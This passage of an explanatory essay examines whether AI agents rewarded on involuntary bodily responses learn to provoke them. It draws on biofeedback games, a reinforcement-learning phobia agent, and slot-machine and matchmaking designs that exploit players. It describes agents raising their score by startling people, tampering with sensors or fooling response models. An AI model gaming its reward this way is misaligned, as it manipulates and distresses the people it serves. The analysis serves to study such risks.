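# AI systems rewarded on involuntary human responses, and whether they learn to provoke them

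## Bodily responses as a training signal

Software can record involuntary bodily reactions, such as a burst of sweating, a faster pulse or goosebumps, and use them to decide what a person sees or hears next. Either a programmer writes the rule that links the reading to the next event, or a learning program finds it by trial and error, using a training score that depends on the reading. Researchers have built such systems for games, therapy, simulated driving and robots. A learning program could raise its score by giving people something they value, or by setting off the reaction directly.

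An early example comes from the game company Valve. Its zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead 2* contains a program, the AI Director, that controls when enemies arrive, where weapons and medical kits lie and when a powerful boss appears. The Director ordinarily estimates how agitated the players are with an intensity score, which rises when a player's character gets into trouble and decays towards zero in quiet stretches. *Biofeedback in Gameplay* (Ambinder, 2011) described an experiment that replaced this estimate with a measurement of the player's sweat. Two metal contacts bandaged to the hand sent the skin's electrical conductance to the computer. The device cost $10 to make, according to PC Gamer's *Watch Valve demonstrate tech to control Portal 2 with your eyes*. The reading affected when the next mob came and which boss the player met, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game Developers Conference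 2011* (2011).

Ambinder reported that players enjoyed the game more with measured than with estimated arousal, and PC Gamer described the gain as a doubling. Ambinder gave neither the number of players nor the survey scores, though. The game may well have been more fun, but his own figures suggest that the sweat reading was a poor measure of that fun. Correlations between features of the skin signal and players' answers about excitement, frustration and challenge ran from −0.39 to 0.25, and two thirds of them lay within 0.1 of zero.

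In a closed loop, a person's measured response determines the next stimulus. Ambinder used one in a second game, *Alien Swarm*, where a countdown ran faster as the player's arousal rose. The faster countdown raised arousal further, which sped up the countdown again, so he needed a decay factor to damp the effect. Later games use similar loops. The review *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026) includes HeartFortress, where more enemies appear when skin conductance shows that the player's arousal is falling, and enemies slow down when the player's heart rate is high.

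### What the sensors record

Most of the responses discussed here come from the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, glands and pupils without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch readies the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch counteracts this. "Reflex", in a broad sense, covers all such involuntary responses, from a startle at a loud noise to goosebumps during a song. Exceptions are rare. *The voluntary control of piloerection* (Heathers, Fayn and colleagues, 2018) describes thirty-two people who can raise goosebumps at will.

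Skin conductance is the most common measure. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and the palm has many sweat glands. The baseline changes slowly with general alertness, while brief rises, called skin conductance responses, follow particular events. Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, looked for these rises between one and four seconds after each result on a simulated slot machine. With that lag, it is hard to tell which event caused which rise in a game that produces an event every second. Novelty, surprise or intensity can help trigger a response, according to *Associations between maths ability mindset, maths task preference and physiological responses*. Some people hardly react, and Hultman and colleagues excluded 23 participants who showed no response to at least half of their wins.

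Heart rate is harder to interpret because it can fall as well as rise. Both branches of the autonomic nervous system act on the heart, whereas only the sympathetic branch drives the sweat glands. After each slot-machine result, the heart slowed for two or three seconds and then sped up. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, showed 56 emotional pictures to 51 people and found that the heart slowed more at the more unpleasant ones. A system that took a rising pulse as its only sign of distress would miss this response.

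The pupil widens with arousal, but it also narrows within a fraction of a second when the light gets brighter. Cuve and colleagues found a strong effect of picture brightness on pupil size and no relation between brightness and what viewers said they felt. A program rewarded for wide pupils could therefore dim the screen instead of arousing the viewer.

Facial muscles react almost at once, and Ambinder says they show both how strong a feeling is and whether it is positive or negative. But people can fake expressions, so the signal is only partly involuntary. The startle reflex, which electrodes on the face can detect, is harder to fake. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes it as robust but notes that it gives a reading only at the moment of the startle, so it cannot track a feeling over time.

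Scalp electrodes record brain potentials, and engineers who train robots are most interested in the error-related potential, a voltage change that occurs after someone perceives a mistake. It comes quickly and without any deliberate act, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) treats it as an attractive substitute for a person's stated judgment. The signal is noisy and varies between people, but in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), decoders built from twelve people's recordings sped up an agent's learning for nearly all of them, including people whose signals the decoders read only moderately well. The potential indicates that someone perceived an error, but not how much they minded it.

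Goosebumps may be a weak sign of deep feeling, despite their reputation as a strong one. *Music-Evoked Emotions* recounts that music researchers have taken them to mark peaks of emotion and have named likely triggers, including crescendos, unexpected harmonies and the entry of a solo voice. In *Piloerection persists throughout repeated exposure to emotional stimuli*, McPhetres, Gao and colleagues (2024) filmed viewers' skin instead of asking them whether they had goosebumps. Half of the 80 viewers had none during seven videos chosen to cause them, and emotion ratings explained about 7% of the variation in who did. In a second study, 27 people watched the same video five times in a row. Ten of the 17 who had goosebumps at any point still had them on the fifth showing, by which time viewers felt less touched and more bored, annoyed and frustrated. McPhetres and colleagues call the decline in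 the number of episodes negligible, which understates a fall in the average from 5.35 to 2.35 per showing. Even so, the goosebumps clearly outlasted much of the feeling.

### Arousal has no direction

Psychologists distinguish arousal, how activated a person is, from valence, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Skin conductance tracks arousal but barely reflects valence. In *Facial thermal variations*, emotional pictures produced larger skin conductance responses than neutral ones, with no difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Film clips produced a similar pattern in *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, though heart rate followed valence more than arousal.

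Present evidence suggests that a system could recover the direction only in part by combining sensors. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled data from more than 200 studies and 8,400 people to test whether each emotion has its own bodily signature, and found that variation was the norm (Medical Xpress, 2018). Cuve and colleagues analysed pupil, skin and heart responses together with viewers' ratings and found two main patterns. One combined bodily responses with reported feelings. The other, which accounted for about a quarter of all the variation, was almost entirely bodily, with ratings contributing less than 1% to it. This second pattern resembled the orienting response, the body's general reaction to anything new or significant, so much of what the sensors pick up may be attention, whatever the person feels.

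### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It repeats this many times and shifts towards the actions that have brought more. Usually the quantity it maximises is a discounted sum,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

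*Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) describes such an agent, intended for treating spider phobia but tested on people without it. The agent controls a virtual spider with six attributes, including size, hairiness and closeness, which give 486 possible spiders. Every 20 seconds it changed one attribute by one step and estimated the person's anxiety from their skin conductance, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The reward was highest when the reading matched a chosen target and fell as the reading moved away from it in either direction. In the paper's worked example, the target is 7 and the first spider produces a reading of 4, for a reward of 0.47. The agent makes the spider move more, which raises the reading to 6 and the reward to 0.93. It then makes the spider jump, and the reading reaches 7, for a reward of 1. The agent uses these results to estimate the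 value of each change to each spider. It usually picks the change with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it picks one at random.

This calculation uses skin conductance as a proxy for fear. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues acknowledge that both amusement and anxiety can raise skin conductance. A physiological reward is computed from a measured or predicted bodily response. A response model can make the prediction, taking the person's place during training. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded the pulse of four people as they steered a simulated car through a maze and trained a neural network to predict the pulse from the view ahead. They used the network's output as part of the reward for a self-driving agent, which received more reward when the predicted response was calmer.

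An optimizer is any process that keeps changing its output to raise a score. A learning agent is one example, and a company that tests versions of a product and keeps whichever scores best is another. Valve's Director is not an optimizer, because its programmers fixed the rule in advance. Valve itself came closer, because Ambinder wanted to find "optimal arousal patterns" and then shape the game to produce them.

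Bodily signals appeal to engineers because they avoid several problems with questionnaires, which interrupt people, come late and depend on memory and candour. Surveys of player experience are common in research but rare in commercial games, according to *Affective Game Computing* (2023). A sweat sensor is cheap and takes readings continuously, so an agent can learn from every step instead of from a single rating at the end. The signal can even precede the event, as in one of McDuff and Kapoor's recordings, where the driver's pulse wave began to shrink before the car hit the wall. Most people cannot fake a skin conductance response to please the experimenter, or suppress one when the stimulus is unwelcome.

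### Three ways to raise the score

Suppose a designer wants an exciting game and rewards an agent for high skin conductance in players. The agent might raise its score by making the game more exciting, as the designer intended.

It might instead add sudden loud noises. The sweating is real and the score rises, but the excitement that the sweating was supposed to indicate is missing. This is provocation, which means raising the measured response by triggering it directly, without producing what it was meant to indicate. Provocation can be as simple as startling someone, which is one way to find the top of a person's skin conductance range. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues mention this method but did not use it, to spare their participants distress. They also limited the agent to changing spiders in small steps, and rewarded closeness to a target. An agent with more options and a reward for the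 highest reading would have had a strong incentive to startle people. People can enjoy provoking these responses too. Ambinder's ideas for multiplayer games include points for "eliciting responses" in other players, and he reports a "high sense of satisfaction when opponents spike".

The last possibility is sensor tampering, where the reading rises without the bodily response it is meant to measure. Movement or a loose electrode can put steep false spikes into a skin conductance record, and Hultman and colleagues removed such stretches by eye. If nobody removed the spikes, a game could increase its reward by making players jerk the hand wearing the sensor. When the reward comes from a model that predicts human responses, an agent can find images for which the model predicts a strong response that no human viewer would have.

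A sensor can record the same response whether a system gave someone an experience they wanted or provoked them against their wishes. For example, a sudden noise that startles the player is part of what they paid for in a horror game, but it is a fault in a meditation app. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about the person that the signal does not contain.

### What the person gets out of it

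That information comes in several forms, which do not rise and fall together. Bodily response is what the sensor tries to measure. Felt pleasure is how good the experience feels at the time. Persistence is how long the person continues or how often they come back. Reflective endorsement is the person's considered judgment afterwards, knowing the facts, that the experience was worth having.

Slot machine designs exploit several of these gaps. Hultman and colleagues compared ordinary losses with near-misses, which are losing results that look almost like wins. Players were equally displeased with both, at 1.58 on a ten-point scale, but near-misses produced a larger skin conductance response. Players' wish to continue depended on the kind of near-miss, even though both kinds produced practically the same amount of sweat. They wanted to go on slightly more than after an ordinary loss when the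 matching symbol stopped just short of the winning line, and slightly less when it slid just past the line.

Reflective endorsement is the hardest of the four to measure, and experimenters leave it out most often. Valve's survey asked players to rate on a nine-point scale how enjoyable they had found the day's experience. This measures the pleasure they remembered a few minutes later, but not what they would say after learning that the game had used their sweat to choose the zombies, or after playing this way every evening for a month.

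It is still unknown whether a system rewarded on an involuntary response learns to produce it regardless of whether the person benefits. Convincing evidence that it does would meet four conditions. The reward must depend on the measured or predicted response. As the system trains, it must shift towards stimuli that raise the response more than those chosen by an untrained system or one with a different reward. People's bodies must actually respond, which excludes tampering with the measurement. Their pleasure or endorsement must also stay flat or fall as the response rises. The spider agent does not qualify, because its designers asked for anxiety. Evidence against this would be a system that had ample opportunity to startle people but learned to do something else, or one whose users sweated more but, knowing how it worked, still thought the time well spent.

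## How slot machines and video games were designed around involuntary responses

Slot-machine makers worked for decades on the sights and sounds that keep people playing, without using sweat sensors. Because governments license gambling, much of this work is on the public record, in hearings and in design papers that officials hold. Makers also patented their inventions and talked to researchers about them. A patent shows that someone thought of a design, but proving that a company built it takes other evidence, such as the design sheet of a machine on a casino floor.

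### Losses that sound like wins

Early slot machines had one payline, a line across the window on which matching symbols win. Video machines let people bet on many lines at once, some of which zigzag across the screen. In an example from the University of Waterloo's *What does winning sound like to you?*, a player bets 10 cents on each of nine lines, 90 cents in total. If one line pays 30 cents and the other eight pay nothing, the player loses 60 cents, but the machine plays a winning jingle. It stays silent only when all nine lines lose, so players have to subtract the stake from the payout themselves to tell whether they made money. The 30-cent result is called a loss disguised as a win, a bet that returns less than the stake but comes with the sights and sounds of a win.

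Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, worked out how often losses disguised as wins occur on a real machine. They used Ontario's freedom-of-information law to obtain the design sheets for four games by International Game Technology (IGT). These PAR sheets list the symbols on each reel and what each combination pays. They then used a computer to go through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of one version of *Lucky Larry's Lobstermania*. A player who bets on one line gets a payout on 5.25% of spins, compared with 33.52% for a player who bets on all 15 lines. But 60.73% of the payouts on 15 lines are smaller than the stake. With 15 lines, about one spin in five is therefore a loss disguised as a win, and only about one in eight returns the stake or more.

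Two-credit and five-credit prizes make up about 70 to 75% of the game's winning hits. A two-credit prize doubles the money of someone who bet one credit on a single line, but someone who bet one credit on each of 15 lines still loses 13 credits. Betting on more lines makes the music play more often without improving the long-run return.

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, built a simulator from the programming documents of another real machine. Its 200 spins contained 134 full losses, 39 losses disguised as wins and 27 actual wins, so most of the winning sounds followed a loss. They add that many gamblers bet the minimum on the maximum number of lines, which produces the most losses disguised as wins.

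Some designers knew that these machines made losses feel like wins. *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005), an anthropologist's study of Las Vegas gamblers and game developers, quotes Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming as saying that players have the impression of winning all the time, when in fact "you're putting 25 in and winning 15 back". Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." The design sheets show that Ontario approved machines with these outcomes, and the interviews show that at least some developers saw the confusion as useful.

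### Virtual reels and the near-miss

A mechanical machine with three reels of 22 stops has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible results, so a jackpot cannot be rarer than 1 in 10,648. A patent by Telnaes (1984), *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, removed this limit. In his design a computer holds a list of numbers that is longer than the list of stops, and each number points to one stop. Some stops get several numbers and others only one. The computer draws a number at random and halts the reel at the matching stop, so the chance of a given stop is

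P(stop) = numbers pointing to that stop ÷ all numbers on the list.

The slot machine's computer chooses each result from a list called a virtual reel, and the physical reels only display that result. In Telnaes's example, a physical reel with 22 stops has two cherries, so a player who counts symbols would expect a cherry 9.1% of the time. The virtual reel has 44 positions, three of which are cherries, so the real chance is 6.8%.

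Telnaes explained that players disliked machines with extra or larger reels because they assumed that such machines paid less often. He therefore thought it important to build a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the law. His patent proves only that he proposed this, but at least one casino used virtual reels. The Four Queens in Las Vegas had been running 44 machines with them for almost three months when Nevada's Gaming Control Board held a hearing on the machines in 1983. *Gaming machine having truly random results*, a later patent, describes virtual reels as an established technique in which the symbols with the highest payouts get only one or a few positions.

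Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, reconstructs the 1983 hearing from the transcript. The president of Elsinore, the company seeking approval, argued that virtual reels made large prizes possible, such as $2,500 on a nickel machine. Two competitors objected. The president of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that if a reel shows four sevens but plays as if it had one, "the player is being visually misled". Raymond Pike, a lawyer for IGT, worried that jackpot symbols would appear above or below the payline more often than they won, which he called false advertising. Yet Bally said it would sell such machines if there was demand, and Pike said IGT would certainly want to offer the extra jackpot symbols if the Board allowed them, because they were "a competitive advantage". The Board approved virtual reels unanimously. One member was reassured by evidence that the machines at the Four Queens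 showed symbols around the payline in fair proportion.

Other machines soon departed from that proportion. By 1988 at the latest, makers were using a technique called clustering, which Harrigan and Dixon found in the Ontario game *Double Diamond Deluxe*. Its virtual reel has 72 positions. One high-paying Double Diamond symbol has a single position, while the blank stops on either side of it have five each. When the reel stops on one of those blanks, the Double Diamond appears just above or below the payline, which happens on average ten times for every time it lands on the payline. If all 22 physical stops were equally likely, the ratio would be two to one.

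Video slots can produce near-misses without virtual reels. *Lobstermania* starts a bonus round when a lobster appears on each of the first three reels of a line. The first reel has two lobsters, the second five and the third six, so players often see lobsters on the later reels after the first has stopped without one.

Harrigan shows that a maker could keep the virtual reel, and with it the bigger jackpots, but prevent clustering by allowing only one blank on each side of a paying symbol. Officials at hearings in 1988 and 1989 had tended to treat near-misses as an unavoidable result of bigger jackpots. The jackpots were not always big, either. Harrigan found published jackpot figures for four games with virtual reels, and none paid more than 1,000 credits on a one-coin bet, which ordinary 22-stop reels could easily support.

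The 1988 and 1989 hearings concerned a different technique, used by the Japanese company Universal. After its machines determined that a player had lost, they picked a losing display from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 that this went too far, and gave Universal until the end of the year to alter nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal's lawyer replied that its rivals were doing the same thing above and below the payline. Pike, again speaking for IGT, admitted to "subliminal inducements" there, but said "we haven't toyed with the pay line."

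The commission accepted that distinction. According to *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* (Harrigan, 2008), the 1989 ruling found programmed near-misses on the payline unacceptable but allowed those that virtual reels created above and below it. This left the more common method in place. One commissioner gave better evidence of near-misses in use than any patent does, saying that some form of them was present in nearly every machine on every casino floor in Nevada. The commissioner hoped that nobody would tinker with them.

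Other regulators set different limits. Draft standards in Ontario from 2007 let a jackpot symbol appear next to the payline up to 12 times for each time it appeared on it, a higher ratio than in *Double Diamond Deluxe*. Australia and New Zealand banned displays that improperly indicate a near-miss. Nevada's current rule, the 2023 revision of the state Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14*, is more general. It requires machines to show the outcome "in an accurate and non-misleading manner" and leaves the details to separate technical standards.

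### Sound and speed

PAR sheets contain a game's mathematics but not its sounds, so the evidence on sound comes from designers and players. Schüll reports that IGT gave each game an average of about 400 sound events for different outcomes. Audio engineers imitated a payout by mixing several recordings of quarters falling on a metal tray, then "fattened up" the result with the sound of falling dollars. According to Adams, designers wanted players to feel that they were winning, so they used noise and flashing symbols to stimulate every sense at once. Most of the sounds served as an encouraging background that players were not supposed to notice.

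Regulators have paid much less attention to sound than to odds. Under Nevada's Regulation 14, a change to a game's graphics, sound or animation does not count as a modification of the machine unless players need it to understand the game. A maker needs approval to alter the odds but may not need it to make a jingle sound happier.

A casino earns more from faster games because people bet more often. Leslie Cummings, an industry analyst whom Schüll quotes, defined a gambler's productivity as the amount of betting per interval and recommended "pruning dead time". She estimated that replacing the pull handle with a button could double play from 300 to 600 games an hour. Harrigan and Dixon timed machines at an Ontario casino with a watch. The mechanical machines allowed a spin about every six seconds, and the video machines allowed one every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour.

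On the video games, players could also stop the reels early by pressing the spin button again or touching a reel, which cut a spin to about 1.5 seconds. A random number determines the result of each spin, so stopping the reels early gives the player no real influence over where they stop, but it does make losing faster. Someone who bets 75 cents a spin on a machine with a 92.5% payback loses an average of about 5.6 cents a spin, or $67.50 an hour at 1,200 spins an hour. Using the stop button every time doubles the hourly loss.

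Sweating lags behind the event that causes it, so a designer who wanted the largest possible response to each result would be unlikely to choose these speeds. They make more sense for a company that measures success by the number of bets.

### Time on device

Schüll's fieldwork shows most clearly what the industry counted. She spent fifteen years doing research in Las Vegas, according to Princeton University Press, the publisher of her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). At a trade convention, she heard a gambling industry panel discuss players' desire for "time-on-device", meaning time spent at the machine. One developer on the panel said players "can really get into that zone" on the newer products.

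Gamblers also used the word "zone". Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk who had spent entire paychecks on two-day binges of video poker, told Schüll that she was "not playing to win" but to stay in the "machine zone where nothing else matters". The psychologist Robert Hunter, who treated gamblers in Las Vegas, said that his patients described numbness or escape rather than excitement. According to MIT News, jackpots irritated one gambler in Schüll's book because she had to wait while the machine added up her winnings. At the casino that Harrigan and Dixon visited, a large win froze the machine for about five minutes until an attendant paid out the cash.

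The heavy slot machine players in Schüll's account wanted something closer to a trance than to excitement, although the jingles and near-misses may well arouse someone who has just sat down. These players are a selected group, so we can't infer from their descriptions how common that state is among people who gamble a few times a year. The descriptions do show that people can keep playing without being excited, and the industry made its money from continued play.

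Makers adjusted their machines accordingly. Gardner Grout of Silicon Gaming told Schüll at the start of an interview that his company wanted to make the most entertaining slot machines, but by the end he was saying that "Hardcore players are not interested in entertainment, or bonuses." The company had spent a lot of time on prize animations, then shortened them so that people could keep playing. It also made its video poker machines deal faster to faster players, and sped them up again when some still found them too slow. Some machines in Australia had an AutoPlay button that let the game run by itself. American machines had none, but one designer told Schüll that players in South Carolina held the play button down with a toothpick.

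One entrepreneur Schüll interviewed was preparing a patent on machines that would pay back less as a shared jackpot grew, on the theory that a $100,000 prize would attract people anyway. The interview is not evidence that any casino installed such machines.

### Loot boxes and matchmaking

Video games and gambling have borrowed from each other. *Skill-Based Electronic Gaming Machines* (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024) describes slot machines with *Space Invaders* as a bonus round. Its example of video games borrowing from gambling is loot boxes, packages of randomly selected in-game items that players buy with real money. The contents are often worth less than the price, so a loot box that opens with a fanfare can work much like a loss disguised as a win.

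Opening a case in Valve's shooter *Counter-Strike* can resemble spinning a slot machine reel. A row of possible items slides past a marker and slows down until one stops under it. A rare item may stop just beside the marker, which looks like a near-miss. Valve built this animation, but watching it doesn't reveal whether the designers also decided how often a rare item would stop in that position. PAR sheets provide that information for slot machines.

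Game companies can also influence how often a person wins by choosing the opponents. Matchmaking software usually pairs players of similar skill. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked at the game company Electronic Arts, proposed in *EOMM* to pair them for engagement instead. Their method predicts how likely each player is to stop playing after a given match, based on their skill and recent results. It then chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total

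Σ [c(i, j) + c(j, i)],

where the sum runs over all pairs and c(i, j) is the predicted chance that player i leaves after facing player j. If the model predicts that someone on a losing streak will quit unless they win, it can find them a weaker opponent, who then has a match that they will probably lose. In a simulation with data from an Electronic Arts game, this kept more people playing than pairing by skill did. The paper establishes that the method works on recorded data, but not that the company used it on live players.

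A patent that the US patent office granted to Activision in 2017 describes a system for encouraging microtransactions by matching a novice with an expert who owns an item the novice might want, such as a particular rifle. If the novice buys the rifle, the system could choose a match in which it is especially effective, so that the purchase feels worthwhile. Activision told reporters that a research team had filed the patent as exploratory work and that no game used it. The patent is good evidence that people at a large game company considered using matchmaking to encourage purchases, but it doesn't show that players encountered such a system.

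### A slow optimizer

Like a learning agent, the gambling industry kept the designs that scored well, with revenue as the score. Time on the machine closely tracked revenue. Machines recorded each player's bets per game, games per minute and hours of play, and a central computer collected the results. Gambling machines grew from 45% of gaming floor space in Nevada in 1980 to 77% by about 2004.

But this optimization was slow, and people had to do it. An agent like the one that adjusted virtual spiders can try a new action every 20 seconds, whereas a new slot machine has to go through designers, a regulator and a casino's purchasing department. Nevada's rules also forbid a machine from changing any of its functions based on its actual hold percentage, the share of bets it has kept, so the companies have to do the learning instead of the machine.

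People could also see what they were doing and object to it. In 1983 IGT's lawyer told regulators that phantom jackpot symbols were deceptive, but by 1989 he was defending them. Competition seems to have affected companies the way a reward affects an agent, because a company that refused a profitable trick would have lost business to one that used it. The case is useful for thinking about AI systems because the outcome did not depend on anyone wanting to mislead players for its own sake.

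The parallel is still only partial. Nothing in these hearings, patents and interviews shows a maker scoring a design by players' sweat or pulse. Makers used the bodily response to prolong play, and cut back the animations when they got in the way of that. An agent rewarded directly for arousal would have no such reason to hold back, and might produce a very different machine. Slot machines therefore show that an optimizer rewarded for something else can discover ways to trigger involuntary responses, but not what happens when the response itself is the reward.

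The industry answers that people choose these machines and like them. Pike told the Nevada commission that the lights, bells and "loud toots" add to the enjoyment, and Adams said that people want entertainment. The University of Waterloo's experiment supports this, as most participants preferred to play with the sound on. Elsinore's president also reasonably pointed out in 1983 that some customers like frequent small payouts while others come to Nevada for a chance at a large jackpot. The industry also argues that problem gambling is confined to a small minority. Schüll accepts that only 1 to 2% of the population meets the criteria for pathological gambling at any time, and that another 3 to 4% has milder problems. But she cites estimates of 20% among regular gamblers, and studies that attribute between 30% and 60% of gambling revenue to problem gamblers.

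The argument from choice would be stronger if players had known the odds. Versions of *Lobstermania* that look identical can pay back from 85% to 96.2% of what players bet. In 1983 a member of Nevada's Gaming Control Board spoke against posting the odds on machines because it would take away "the mystery, the excitement and entertainment". Players may have enjoyed themselves, but enjoyment that depends on not knowing the odds falls short of reflective endorsement.

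Documents also cannot show that a feature had the effect its makers wanted. For example, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed the experiments and found inconsistent evidence that near-misses keep people playing, although designers, regulators and critics have all tended to assume that they do. Near-misses may have spread through Nevada's casinos because they raised revenue. But they cost a casino nothing, so makers could also have copied them from one another without finding out whether they worked.

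## What laboratory studies of gamblers and players measured

A jingle or a near-miss may arouse players without making them bet for longer, so experimenters have to measure arousal and betting time separately. Most have measured only arousal. They usually seat a person at a slot machine or a simulator, attach electrodes to the fingers of one hand, and have the machine mark the recording when the last reel stops. They then compare the average skin conductance response to each kind of outcome. Much of this work comes from one group at the University of Waterloo in Ontario.

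### Losses disguised as wins

In 2010 Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues in the Waterloo group published *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, a test of whether the body responds to a loss disguised as a win as it does to a real win. They recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year, because regular gamblers might already have learned to react to winning sounds. The students played a real *Lobstermania* machine that the researchers had rewired to signal each result to the recorder. Each student received $200 to insert and bet $3.75 a spin, on all 15 lines, for two 15-minute sessions. They earned $10 for taking part and up to $20 more if they did well.

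Among the 40 students with usable sweat recordings, sweat responses to losses disguised as wins were about as large as responses to wins, and both were larger than responses to ordinary losses. The effect was modest, and the kind of outcome accounted for about 8% of the variation. The heart slowed most after real wins, and its response to losses disguised as wins did not differ clearly from its response to ordinary losses. Dixon and colleagues attributed this to the extra flashing symbols and unusual sounds that come with a real win. A program that read only sweat would have confused real wins with losses disguised as wins, but adding heart recordings might have allowed it to distinguish them.

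In *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward-positivity event-related potential*, Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024) had 32 people play a simple simulated slot machine. They measured the reward positivity, an electrical brain response that follows outcomes a person judges to be good or better than expected. It was larger after losses disguised as wins than after clear losses.

Experienced gamblers may react less. In *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Larche and colleagues (2017) tested 132 slot players from an Ontario casino, whose average age was 56. Every 250 spins on the simulator included 67 losses disguised as wins, yet players sweated no more after these than after ordinary losses. Small real wins had no larger effect, so these players may have been used to small payouts. They did use more force to start the next spin after a loss disguised as a win than after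 an ordinary loss, which the researchers treat as another sign of arousal.

### What the sound adds

*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of a slot machine's sound separately from its visual effects. The 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue, played 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Both sessions contained 144 losses, 28 losses disguised as wins and 28 wins, with the same animated symbols and highlighted lines.

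Sweat responses were larger with the sound on. The jingles played only after payouts, but the data do not show whether the extra sweating occurred only on those spins. Players also rated the session with sound as more arousing, though the averages were only 1.0 with sound and 0.8 without, on a scale where 1 means "slightly" and 4 means "extremely". The sound made no difference to how much players' hearts slowed, how pleasant they found the session, or their scores on a questionnaire that covered positive and negative feelings, tension and absorption in the game.

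Even so, 66 of the 91 players who stated a preference chose the session with sound. Dixon and colleagues infer that players found the arousal pleasurable. But pleasantness ratings did not change, which counts against that inference, and people can prefer a session for other reasons. Five players thought they had won more with the sound on, although both sessions paid the same.

Players overestimated how often they had won more than they bet, and the sound increased the error. Their estimates averaged 36 times with sound and 33 without, when the true number was 28. If they had counted every loss disguised as a win as a real win, they would have said 56. The average player therefore seems to have recognized most of the disguised losses, but slightly fewer with sound. Moderate-risk and problem gamblers gave higher estimates than the others.

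### How arousing is a near-miss?

Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2011), in *Psychophysiological arousal signatures of near-misses in slot machine play*, tested 65 people, from novices to problem gamblers, on a three-reel simulator. Three red sevens paid a jackpot of 2,500 credits. In the near-misses they analysed, the first two reels stopped on red sevens and the third showed its seven just off the payline. The average skin conductance response was 0.87 microsiemens for these near-misses, 0.09 for wins and 0.08 for ordinary losses. Players' hearts also slowed more after near-misses. Gambling experience made no significant difference, though novices and occasional players had the highest averages.

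Dixon and colleagues wanted to choose between two explanations of how players respond to near-misses. If players mistake a near-miss for a kind of win, they should sweat more than after an ordinary loss but no more than after a win. If the near-miss frustrates them, they might sweat more than after a win, since earlier experiments had found larger responses to frustrating events than to pleasant ones. The researchers interpreted their result as support for the frustration explanation. But ordinary wins in this game paid 5, 15 or 25 credits, so a near-miss fell just short of a prize at least 100 times larger than any of these wins. The researchers had kept the wins small to make the jackpot stand out, and they acknowledge that larger wins might have produced responses closer to those for near-misses.

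A Swedish experiment suggests that the size of the win matters. Hultman and colleagues gave 270 people aged 18 to 22 a game in which every win paid 100 kronor (about €10) on a 15-krona bet, with a melody, applause and the word "Jackpot!". Near-misses fell short of the same prize. Wins produced the largest sweat response, at 0.60 on the study's logarithmic scale, compared with 0.37 for near-misses and 0.32 for ordinary losses. The difference between near-misses and ordinary losses was reliable in women but not in men. The analysis covered only 178 people, partly because the researchers lost 69 recordings to an equipment failure, including those of everyone who had scored high for problem gambling.

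According to Hultman and colleagues, most earlier studies agree with the Swedish result that near-misses arouse people more than ordinary losses do, but not more than wins. The much larger response in the 2011 experiment may therefore reflect its 2,500-credit jackpot more than a general effect of near-misses.

The simulator in the 2017 casino study paid 100 credits for either three gramophones or the three parts of a stereo. The stereo parts stood out on the screen and came with distinctive sounds. Players sweated more after narrowly missing the stereo than after ordinary losses, but not after narrowly missing the gramophones. Since the prize was the same, the presentation must account for much of the difference. Completing the stereo produced a larger response than narrowly missing it.

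Near-misses affected players' bodies more than their pace of play. Gamblers usually pause after a win and bet again quickly after a loss. In the version of the game without a stop button, Dixon and colleagues found that players paused no longer after narrowly missing the stereo than after any other loss, even though they sweated more.

### The stop button

The 2017 study mainly tested the stop button, which halts the reels early without changing the result. Each person played 250 spins in which they had to use the button and 250 without it. With the button, sweat responses were about 11% larger on the study's transformed scale, and players used about 25% more force to start the next spin. Yet 91 of the 125 who gave an opinion preferred the game without it.

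About 14% agreed that the button made wins more likely, even though Ontario machines have signs stating that it does not. People who preferred the game with the button believed this more strongly than others did. Dixon and colleagues suggest that some players were trying to stop the reels on a winning combination, and that the effort carried over into the next spin. Some of the extra sweating may instead have come from movement, because using the button meant pulling the control twice per spin rather than once.

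This experiment fixed the number of spins, so it could not show whether the button prolongs play. Dixon and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ladouceur and Sévigny in which players chose to play twice as many spins when they had a stopping device. That is a large increase in bets, but not necessarily in playing time, because stopping the reels early shortens each spin.

### Loot boxes

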